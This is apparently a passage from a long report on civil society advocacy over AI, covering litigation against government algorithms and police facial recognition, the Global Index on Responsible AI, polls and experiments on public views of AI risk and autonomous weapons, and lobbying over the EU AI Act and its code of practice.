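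Banning the score wouldn't end targeted checks. In November 2026, La Quadrature du Net opened a second lawsuit over several thousand benefit checks a year that begin with a police request. An officer only has to suspect someone and doesn't have to give a reason. These requests are more arbitrary than a formula, and they are harder to study because there is no code to obtain.

### Police facial recognition in Britain

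British campaigners have had some success against the police, who usually have the strongest claims to secrecy. The civil liberties group Liberty supported Ed Bridges of Cardiff in a case against South Wales Police over facial recognition cameras that compared passers-by with a watchlist. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. It also found the force's assessment of the privacy risks inadequate.

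The judges also found that the force had breached its equality duty, because it had never checked whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. The court thought it understandable that the manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but said this did not excuse the police, who could not hand their duty over to a supplier. As in the Netherlands, the plaintiff did not have to prove that the software was biased.

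The ruling changed how the police use facial recognition but did not end its use. South Wales Police rewrote its policy and resumed live use in 2022. Tests by the National Physical Laboratory, published in 2023, found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the setting the police used, although more lenient settings produced more false matches for Black people. Police forces have since expanded their use of the technology, and in December 2025 the government began consulting on a dedicated legal framework for it.

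### When secrecy is justified

Governments say that people will cheat a system once they know how it works. The strength of this argument depends on what the system measures. A claimant who learns that frequent changes to a file attract attention can make fewer of them. But claimants cannot easily stop being disabled or having a low income, and lying about such things is the fraud that inspectors look for.

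CNAF's conduct weakens its case for secrecy. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, CNAF refused to disclose the code in use, then published the new version, and five days later was still defending secrecy in court. The plaintiffs also asked for the model that CNAF had just retired and got no answer, although there is little reason to fear that anyone will game a model no longer in use.

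The argument for secrecy is stronger for the police, since a published watchlist would warn the people on it, but a government can still show its evidence to a judge or an auditor in confidence. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which has legal access that campaign groups lack, examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that six failed its basic requirements. Such audits protect sensitive details and still let the public learn the result, though the auditors choose which systems to examine.

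### Comparing 135 governments

Lawsuits and audits cover a few systems in a few countries. The Global Index on Responsible AI, from the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, compares governments worldwide. Like a scorecard of companies' published practices, it grades governments' laws and programmes without testing any AI system.

Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology*, explain how they made the second edition. A researcher in each country looked for laws, policies, government programmes and civil society projects from November 2023 to September 2025, using documents in the original languages. Coordinators and then global reviewers checked the evidence and the coding, and a central team looked for inconsistencies between countries. Governments had no say in whether the index included them. The score, out of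 100, is:

score = (0.6 × government policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × background conditions) × penalty

The measures of background conditions, such as the rule of law and digital skills, come from existing datasets. A penalty applies to governments with documented uses of AI that pose an unacceptable risk to rights, such as mass biometric surveillance. One case lowers a country's score by 4 percent, and four or more lower it by 10 percent.

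The average score was about 35, with developed countries averaging 55 and developing countries 27. Adams and colleagues found some commitment to responsible AI in 128 of the 135 countries, but they found evidence that governments were carrying out only 55 percent of the policies that existed. About 58 percent of countries had a policy on AI transparency in general, more than three times the share that require disclosure of government systems. Researchers found credible evidence of unacceptable uses in 35 countries.

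France ranked fourth and the Netherlands fifth, even though both are among those 35. The penalty is too small to outweigh a good set of policies, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a country engaged in serious violations can still score fairly well. China ranked 42nd. The penalty may also fall on the wrong governments, since researchers can count only abuses that somebody has made public. A country with a free press and active watchdogs can lose points for a scandal that would have stayed hidden elsewhere.

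The index's scoring rewards governments for having policy documents. Each policy can earn up to 16 points, up to 12 of them for the type of document. A guideline gets 7 of those 12, and where the index separates binding documents from voluntary ones, binding ones earn only one more point. This fits badly with the report's main criticism, that too many countries rely on voluntary commitments. A policy that exempts defence and security loses only a tenth of its points.

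The index can also count one law many times. It recorded 76 cases of protections becoming binding since the first edition, and 51 of them came from the EU's AI Act, which the researchers credited to each of the 21 EU countries they covered. Small changes in method move some countries far up or down the ranking. South Africa ranked 77th, but other reasonable ways of calculating the scores put it anywhere from 48th to 79th. Ranks at the top and bottom of the table vary much less.

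The civil society measure is the weakest part. In four of the five policy areas, researchers record up to six projects by civil society organisations and score each by the share of listed topics it covers. One area has four topics, including transparency and fairness. A country whose only recorded project there was a lawsuit about transparency would score about 0.06 out of 1, which is 0.25 for covering one of the four topics multiplied by 0.25 for having only one project. A country with four awareness campaigns that each mentioned all four topics would score the full 1, even if nobody noticed them. Adeleke and colleagues gave civil society a low weight partly because the data vary so much between countries.

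The index's fifth area measures whether governments let civil society take part. Of the 73 countries with a national AI policy, 37 consulted civil society organisations while drafting it and 25 promised them a continuing role. The report gives both 36 and 40 as the number of countries with a working mechanism for participation, so that count is uncertain.

The Global Index on Responsible AI is more useful for finding civil society work than for ranking it. It documents 615 civil society projects, many in places that English-language studies overlook. Using the first edition, the Global Center on AI Governance reported that groups outside government were working on responsible AI in 30 of the 41 African countries covered, and that they often did more on inclusion than their governments. That count included universities and companies, which the second edition leaves out, so comparing the two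 editions can't show whether civil society has become more active.

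## Surveys and experiments on public understanding of AI risk

Advocacy groups also appeal directly to the public, hoping that informed or worried citizens will put pressure on companies and governments. Their campaigns can change what people know about how AI works and fails, how concerned they are about it, and what they are willing to do. Researchers measure these in different ways:

- The best measure of knowledge is a test with right and wrong answers, or a task that requires understanding, such as resisting a chatbot that argues only one side. Many surveys just ask people how much they have heard about AI, which partly measures confidence.
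- To measure concern, researchers ask people how likely or serious a harm is, or whether they agree with a warning about it.
- Willingness to act is harder to measure because it costs nothing to tell a pollster that you support a law. Researchers learn more from whether people sign a petition, give money, protest or change their vote.

More knowledge doesn't necessarily lead to more support for action. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) concludes that people become aware of AI through exposure to information, but that their support for regulation depends more on trust and how risky they think AI is. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, did find that people who knew more about AI favoured regulation more. But people who already worry about AI may read more about it, so this finding doesn't prove that teaching people about AI would increase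 their support for regulation.

### What public appeals asked for

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for at least six months. Silicon Valley did not heed the letter, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The statement contained no specific demands, which probably made it easier to sign.

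The Future of Life Institute's Superintelligence Statement of 22 October 2025 proposed a ban on superintelligence, or AI vastly more capable than humans, until there was strong public support and scientific agreement on safety. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon among the supporters. The statement had over 50,000 signatories soon after its launch, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and the Future of Life Institute's website later showed 134,015.

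Many people signed the statement, but signing takes little effort, and the signature count doesn't measure how many people the campaign persuaded. There was also no obvious official who could grant the statement's request, whereas the letters about OpenAI's restructuring asked two attorneys general to intervene.

The Future of Life Institute's next big appeal, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), was broader. It dates from a January meeting in New Orleans, and its preamble rejects a "race to replace" people in their jobs, relationships and decisions. In March the institute began an $8 million advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", aimed at voters in five states. Dawn (2026) reported that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House call the institute's work "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China.

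Other appeals aim at leaders and experts more than the general public. In July 2026, Stanford's Digital Economy Lab organised "We Must Act Now", a letter urging economists, policymakers and technology leaders to prepare for mass job losses and other economic risks. More than 2,500 people signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. The same month, a meeting at the Vatican adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons.

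Some groups mainly try to educate the public. The Center for AI Safety publishes a free newsletter for readers without a technical background that also points them to its textbook and course. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. The short film *Slaughterbots* (2017), which the Future of Life Institute made with Stuart Russell, used a fictional story about swarms of tiny armed drones to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons.

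The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes nationwide protests in July 2026 against data centres, the buildings that house the computers running AI. Protesting takes more effort than signing a letter, but people may object to a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills, even if they have no view on whether AI is dangerous.

### What opinion polls show

Americans became much more worried about AI in 2023. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in late 2022, 52 percent in August 2023 and 50 percent in 2025. The jump came just after the pause letter and the extinction statement, but millions of people had also just started using ChatGPT, so the rise can't be attributed to the campaigns alone.

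Concern was still high in 2026. In a poll of 1,559 US adults on 25–27 July, YouGov (2026) found that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 24 percent at about the right pace and 2 percent too slowly. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents chose "too quickly". The Hugging Face attack became public that month and may have temporarily raised concern.

Polls also show broad support for regulating AI, but their questions are often easy to agree with. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* asked people how far they agreed or disagreed "that AI requires regulation", on a seven-point scale. On average they agreed, and neither their political ideology nor their trust in government made much difference. In a US poll reported by the Future of Life Institute in late 2025, nearly 70 percent of voters considered oversight of AI companies extremely or very important. Because the questions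 differ, these results can't show whether support is rising. They also don't show which rules people would accept if those rules made products more expensive or delayed useful ones.

In February, the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) made 1,004 likely US voters choose between two opposing statements, which is one way to avoid easy agreement. More than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI systems and wanted companies held accountable for harm. The result depends on how fairly the pollster words the less popular statement. The institute also reported that voters rejected "fast-and-loose development", but hardly anyone would defend development described that way.

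Even experts are sensitive to wording. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, one group gave a median probability of 5 percent that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group, asked about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10 percent. These forecasts are inconsistent, because a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine.

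The same caution applies to the extinction statement. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed with it in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. In 2024, about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. The difference doesn't show that support fell, because Harvard students are not typical voters. The statement also places AI beside nuclear war and pandemics, and respondents can agree that all three should be priorities without giving up anything for them.

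### Whether warnings change people's minds

A single reading session can change some opinions about AI, at least for a few minutes. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing.

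Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two explanations predict the data. A change in readers' views of AI's effect on society predicted the data about 147,000 times better than no change. For safety testing, the figure was 37. The safety testing result is also weaker because readers answered different questions about testing before and after the reading, and the analysis had no comparison group, so the new questions may have caused some of the apparent change. The results were inconclusive on whether readers became more worried about humans losing control of AI, one of the main fears such warnings are meant to raise.

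The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems. Some versions described the technology in human terms, for example by discussing how models "think", and others avoided such language. The wording made little or no difference to most of the opinions measured. Campaigners' choice of verbs therefore probably matters less than their arguments, although Hou and colleagues point out that years of exposure to humanlike language might affect opinions even if one session doesn't.

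Kestin and Soares studied persuasion at a live event. In March 2026 Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin, a physicist there, then presented counterarguments. Of about 180 people who came, 89 answered the same questions before and after. They were asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent loss of human power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, and their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The share agreeing with the extinction statement rose from 93 to 96 percent.

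The talk affected newcomers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. This is consistent with experts having already heard the arguments, but ten people are too few to be sure.

This is weak evidence about the wider public. The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half didn't complete both surveys. The study had no control group, and people who had just spent an hour hearing about extinction may have felt they should report more worry. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors. A campaign could reasonably conclude that a good talk impresses interested newcomers, but not that it would impress people who would never attend one.

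### The distraction argument

Critics have long complained that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how societies assess risk, discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some critics also suspect the companies' motives. An essay in Undark argues that AI developers sacrifice far less by drawing attention to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with present harms.

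Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings make individuals care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each worked in much the same way:

1. The researchers assigned people at random to read five headlines, with short opening texts, about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in content and not in style.
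2. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years and how great its impact would be.
3. The researchers compared each group's ratings with those of the control group. If the critics were right, people who had read about existential risk should have rated immediate harms lower.

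The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few effects will appear by chance, so the last column uses p-values adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
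| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

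The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Only one result suggests that they distracted people from immediate harms. In May, the perceived impact of those harms fell by 0.42, but the fall narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

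The critics' claim about individuals therefore looks wrong, at least for the short period after reading a few headlines. But the experiment let people rate everything highly, whereas a legislature with time for one AI bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly notes that the experiments leave open whether existential warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

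The evidence on institutions is thinner. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, found the distraction argument largely unsupported because attention to immediate harms had not fallen and in some cases had grown. This is reassuring but not decisive, since attention might have grown even faster without the warnings. California has legislated on both catastrophic and immediate harms, passing SB 53 on catastrophic risk in 2025 and the No Robo Bosses Act on automated firing a year later, but it is only one state and an unusually active one.

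### Attitudes to autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. Opponents have an unusual reason to commission polls about these weapons, because the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war dating from 1899, appeals to the "public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Campaigners argue that the weapons offend that conscience. The political scientist Charli Carpenter argued in Good Authority that if the public conscience matters, researchers should measure it. Her 2013 survey found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed the weapons.

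The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, has commissioned several international polls. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports one such poll, of 20,505 adults in 28 countries. Ipsos described weapons "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention" and asked respondents how they felt about their use in war. On average, 61 percent opposed it, 21 percent supported it and 17 percent had no opinion. India was the only country with majority support, at 56 percent, though the Indian sample was more urban, educated or affluent than the country's population. Opposition was almost unchanged from 2018 and higher than in 2017.

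Among the opponents, 66 percent said the weapons crossed a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, while 42 percent worried about technical failures. Human Rights Watch used the results in *Killer Robots* (2021) to call for strong preventive measures after diplomatic talks had stalled. YouGov had conducted an earlier campaign poll in ten European countries in October 2019, in which seven in ten people wanted their country to support work on a ban, according to Stop Killer Robots' *New European poll shows public favour banning killer robots*.

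Experiments suggest that public opposition to autonomous weapons is less firm than it looks. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that it weakened when people read scenarios in which the weapons were more useful than the alternatives. Carpenter criticised the experiment in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), published on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. Horowitz replied on the same blog, in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), that they agreed on much, including that public opposition was widespread in principle, and differed mainly over survey methods.

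A later experiment by Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf tested people's reasons for objecting to autonomous weapons. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!*, participants quickly came to prefer the autonomous weapon when it was less likely than a human-operated one to hit the wrong target. Reminding them about commanders' responsibility, or about the indignity of being killed by a machine, had little effect. This seems at odds with the Ipsos poll, in which the moral objection was the most popular, but people may sincerely object to machines that kill and object even more to killing the wrong person.

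The experiments have their own bias because they tell participants things that perhaps nobody would know in a real war, such as which weapon makes fewer mistakes. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a notice of a newer cross-national experiment, adds that earlier experiments focused almost entirely on Americans and often used "terrorist" targets, which may have raised approval.

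*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) covers a wider range of military uses. For the study, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. Respondents rated six uses of AI on a scale from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

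The autonomous defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The wording may explain part of the difference from the campaign's polls, since a system that defends soldiers on a battlefield sounds less sinister than one that independently selects and attacks targets. The surveys also took place five years apart, before and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

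Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. The survey can't establish why, but some respondents may think that such a powerful technology is too dangerous to leave to their enemies. Campaigns that make people more afraid of AI may therefore not turn them against military AI.

Survey questions about human control produce clearer majorities. A Morning Consult poll of 2,200 US adults in March 2026 found that 75 percent wanted decisions about lethal force to involve "meaningful human judgment rather than being left entirely to AI systems". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published the result during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of AI, as Rocco (2026) reports in *New Poll*. The result is better evidence of public support for requiring human oversight than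 for a total ban, because respondents could want a human in charge and still accept a highly automated defence system.

### Whether literacy programmes work

The most encouraging evidence on AI literacy comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which tested a very short lesson. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their political views. Some first read the lesson, which warned that people can instruct chatbots to persuade or manipulate, and that chatbots may present only one side of an issue. The chatbots argued about housing policy in the first experiment and about one of 15 political topics in the second.

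People who had read the warning changed their views about 48 percent less than those who had not (95 percent confidence interval, 37 to 60 percent). In absolute terms the effect was small, a reduction of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Adding which side the chatbot would take to the warning made no detectable difference. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general, so it doesn't seem to have worked by making people suspicious of everything. But the experiments didn't test whether warned people also resist a chatbot that is correcting a false belief. If they do, such warnings would be less useful.

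Orchinik and Rand measured opinions right after the conversation. Someone who meets a persuasive chatbot a month later may have forgotten the warning, or may not realise it applies. Hou and colleagues tested their participants' understanding, and about nine in ten answered at least seven of nine questions correctly. But participants took these tests immediately after each article, and the researchers used them only to exclude careless readers.

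None of these studies shows that a course, newsletter, book or film gives people lasting knowledge of AI. Subscriber counts and sales figures don't measure what anyone learned. Testing only people who finish a course wouldn't show what it taught them, because they probably knew and cared more about AI than average before they started.

A programme with more applicants than places could run a fair test cheaply by choosing students at random and comparing them with those still on the waiting list. Six months later, the organisers could ask both groups factual questions and give them a practical task, such as finding the mistakes in a chatbot's answer. They could also check whether the students had become more willing to act, for example by inviting both groups to write to a representative about an AI bill.

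## Case studies of influence on AI laws

Influence on laws is easier to study than influence on public opinion because legislatures publish drafts, amendments and votes. Researchers can compare what a group asked for with the final text (preference attainment) and follow the steps in between (process tracing).

Groups mostly publicise their wins, which makes it hard to choose which campaigns to study. Suppose groups send open letters supporting 20 bills and five pass. Someone who studied only those five might conclude that open letters work, because they would not see the 15 letters that failed. Failed campaigns therefore matter as much as successful ones, and European rights groups, Californian safety groups and the US technology industry have all had major failures.

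### What rights groups won and lost in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament adopted its own version in June 2023, and in December it agreed a compromise with the Council, which represents national governments. The final Act bans a few uses of AI and applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants.

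A coalition of digital rights and human rights groups worked on the Act for three years. In Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), the coalition compared its demands with the nearly final text. The main results were:

| What the coalition wanted | What the Act does |
|---|---|
| A ban on live facial recognition in public | Bans police use, with exceptions |
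| A ban on facial recognition in recorded footage | Allows it, with safeguards the coalition considers weak |
| A ban on emotion recognition | Bans it at work and in education, but not for police or migration authorities |
| Assessments of the effect on fundamental rights | Requires them for some high-risk systems, but with no explicit duty to prevent harm |
| A public register of who uses high-risk AI | Covers public authorities but not private companies, and keeps police and migration entries secret |
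| No blanket exemption for national security | Contains one |
| Disclosure of AI's energy use | Makes developers of general-purpose models document it |

The Commission's 2021 draft already banned police from using live facial recognition in public, with exceptions, so the campaign for a complete ban gained very little. The coalition did gain fundamental-rights assessments and provisions on energy use, which the draft lacked. But the final Act weakened the rules on high-risk systems. The draft applied the full duties to every use on the high-risk list, whereas the Act lets a provider decide that its system isn't high-risk. The coalition blames heavy lobbying by industry for this change.

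Biometric surveillance was the clearest failure. In November 2021, more than 100 civil society organisations called for changes to the draft, according to the Green European Journal. Parliament's version completely banned live facial recognition in public, and Pop, in *Protecting fundamental rights in the age of AI*, judged that Parliament's amendments arguably improved the Act's safeguards significantly. Negotiators removed the ban in December. The Green European Journal reports that France had lobbied aggressively for softer rules because it wanted to use AI against crime and terrorism. This suggests that the groups had Parliament's support but lost to national governments. Comparing only the first and final texts would miss this, because the ban appeared only in Parliament's version.

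The coalition's best claim to a success is that it "successfully convinced" the EU institutions to require fundamental-rights assessments. This is plausible, since the groups asked for them and the first draft had none. But EU data protection law already required similar assessments of privacy risks. Legislators also knew about the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and may have wanted the assessments for their own reasons. The duty to involve outside groups in the assessments was dropped late in the negotiations. The evidence for the coalition's influence is therefore moderate. An amendment copied from its proposals, or a negotiator's confirmation, would make the evidence much stronger.

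*The AI Act Roller Coaster* (Palmiotto, 2025) uses process tracing to study why protection for fundamental rights rose and fell as the Act went through the EU institutions. Palmiotto notes that views within the institutions differed widely on how AI threatens rights and what to do about it. Campaigners may not have needed to persuade a member of Parliament who already worried about surveillance, but they could still have supplied the arguments and wording.

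### How the groups experienced the negotiations

Ki, Long and colleagues (2024) asked civil society groups about their part in the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and on an AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. For *Beyond Code*, a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, they contacted 17 organisations and interviewed the six that responded, for 30 to 45 minutes each, between April and June 2024.

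The interviewees relied heavily on informal contacts, sometimes messaging parliamentary assistants on WhatsApp. Building such contacts took years and was difficult for groups far from Brussels. One interviewee said that official consultations could feel like box-ticking, but that many decision-makers were willing to talk seriously. The groups had least access to the final closed-door talks between the Commission, Parliament and the Council. One interviewee's coalition had won Parliament's support for a ban on mass surveillance, but the ban was dropped during these talks.

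The Council of Europe's AI treaty was a second failure for civil society groups. They participated actively in the committee that did the preparatory work, but its successor drafted much of the treaty in closed working groups and told them the results afterwards. One interviewee said open letters had no effect. The United States, which took part as an observer, pressed for separate rules for companies, and the treaty lets each country decide whether to apply it to its private sector.

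Ki and colleagues show how these groups experienced the negotiations, not how much influence they had. Six organisations are a small sample, and the ones that replied may have had the strongest feelings. Groups that lost also have a reason to blame a closed process rather than their own arguments. WISERD's *Civil society perspectives on AI in the EU*, an analysis of 400 position papers, found similar feelings of marginalisation. But those papers responded to a consultation on the Commission's 2020 white paper, an early discussion document, so they can't show how the Commission treated the groups once it was writing the Act.

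### What studies of lobbying can measure

Companies had far more meetings with officials than other groups did. Corporate Europe Observatory, a watchdog that campaigns against corporate influence, calculated that corporate interests accounted for 66 percent of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held on the AI Act in 2023. The figure for senior Commission officials was 86 percent.

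This probably helped the companies. In a study of EU lobbying in general, Logeart (2025) found that organisations with access to policymakers were more likely to succeed, especially if they had more meetings or met more senior officials. Logeart also used the turnover of policymakers between terms to study why, and concluded that political connections mattered more than the information lobbyists supplied. If that holds for AI, hiring more technical experts won't do much to close the gap between advocacy groups and companies.

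Lake (2026), in *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, reached a result that seems to point the other way. Lake took 326 position papers from the white paper consultation and used a fixed set of rules to pick out sentences on themes such as fundamental rights, innovation and oversight. This turned each document into a list of numbers showing how much it emphasised each theme. Lake grouped papers with similar emphases into six clusters and compared each cluster with the white paper and the final Act, using a standard measure called cosine similarity:

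similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

Here A and B are the two lists. A result of 1 means that the documents give the themes the same relative weight, and 0 means that they have no themes in common. Lake then calculated how each cluster's position had changed:

change = similarity to the final Act − similarity to the white paper

All six clusters moved further from the official text. Papers about technical governance, such as standards and risk assessment, moved least, followed by rights-oriented papers, and papers focused on industry's concerns or on innovation moved most. (One chart's caption gives negative numbers the opposite meaning, but the formula supports the reading in the thesis's main text.) If companies had simply used money to get the law they wanted, we would expect their papers to match it more closely.

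However, the measure captures topics rather than demands. A company that opposes outside certification and a charity that supports it may look alike because both write a lot about certification. Any law also covers duties and enforcement more fully than a discussion paper does, whoever lobbied on it. Lake accepts this and makes no causal claims. The industry papers' similarity could fall even while companies won the right to decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk.

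Another master's thesis, *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics* (Loehr, 2022), also compared texts by computer and found that civil society groups had done better than expected. It appeared two years before the final Act, so it could not cover what they lost in the last round of negotiations.

### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The Act left many details of the rules for general-purpose models to a voluntary code of practice. Companies that follow the code can more easily show that they comply with the law. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting it in September 2024, with comments from about 1,000 participants. According to Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they published drafts in November, December and March, and the final version on 10 July 2025.

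The third draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice moved risks to fundamental rights, along with child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, to a list of risks that companies could choose whether to consider. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected within days in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It then joined other groups and academics in a letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), which asked the European Commission to return these risks to the required list. The signatories warned that outside evaluators would otherwise look only at the risks a company had chosen.

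The final code gave civil society groups part of what they wanted. Companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for large-scale risks, but only four dangers automatically count as such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the campaign group WITNESS saw some of the changes as an important response to civil society's calls.

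But Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also complained that protecting fundamental rights had suddenly become voluntary. CDT first objected about a week before the legislators' letter became public, so it could have influenced them. The joint letter came afterwards and cited the legislators' letter. Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, credited lawmakers for the final code's provisions on rights and said that companies had won concessions too. The legislators probably had more influence than the groups, because the Commission has to work with them on other laws.

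Groups can also get what they want because companies want the same thing. An early draft of the code included measures to stop AI systems from producing text or images that infringe copyright. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that defends the public's right to use creative works, feared that these measures would force companies to filter what users create. AI developers also objected, and the experts dropped the measures from the second draft. Measured by preference attainment, COMMUNIA would get the highest score for influence here, even if the experts had listened only to the companies.

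Corporate Europe Observatory and the German watchdog LobbyControl said that the drafting of the AI Code of Practice favoured industry. Their report, described in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), drew on interviews and lobbying papers. They found that AI developers, including 15 US companies, were invited to special workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. At other workshops, civil society groups and small companies could do little more than use emojis to vote for questions and comments. A Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunities through the same channels.

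The Commission's general denial doesn't answer the specific claim about special workshops. The workshops may have been justified, since only the developers could say how the rules would work in practice. But Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) said in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies got privileged access again near the end of the process, when changes are hardest for others to answer.

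It is harder to show that access changed the text. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and the third draft was weaker on fundamental rights. The experts said they wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks many companies already used. They could have reached that view without lobbying or taken it from the companies in the workshops. Industry also did not get everything it wanted. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a statement from a technology trade association, still called the final code a disproportionate burden.

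Companies' allies, like civil society groups, complained that the other side had better access. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, criticised the code as too prescriptive and described its working groups as led by "members of civil society".

The two watchdogs also accused the Commission of hiring consultants with conflicts of interest to support the drafting of the AI code. In a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, they pointed out that one consultancy, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024 (Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The award is good evidence of a commercial relationship, but it doesn't show that Wavestone changed the code's text.

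### How the EU rules changed after the Act passed

Civil society groups can win a provision and then see it delayed before it takes effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to simplify the AI Act, and in June 2026 the European Parliament approved a delay to many of the duties for high-risk AI. The main duties moved from August 2026 to December 2027, including the fundamental-rights assessments, which the coalition can most plausibly claim as a success.

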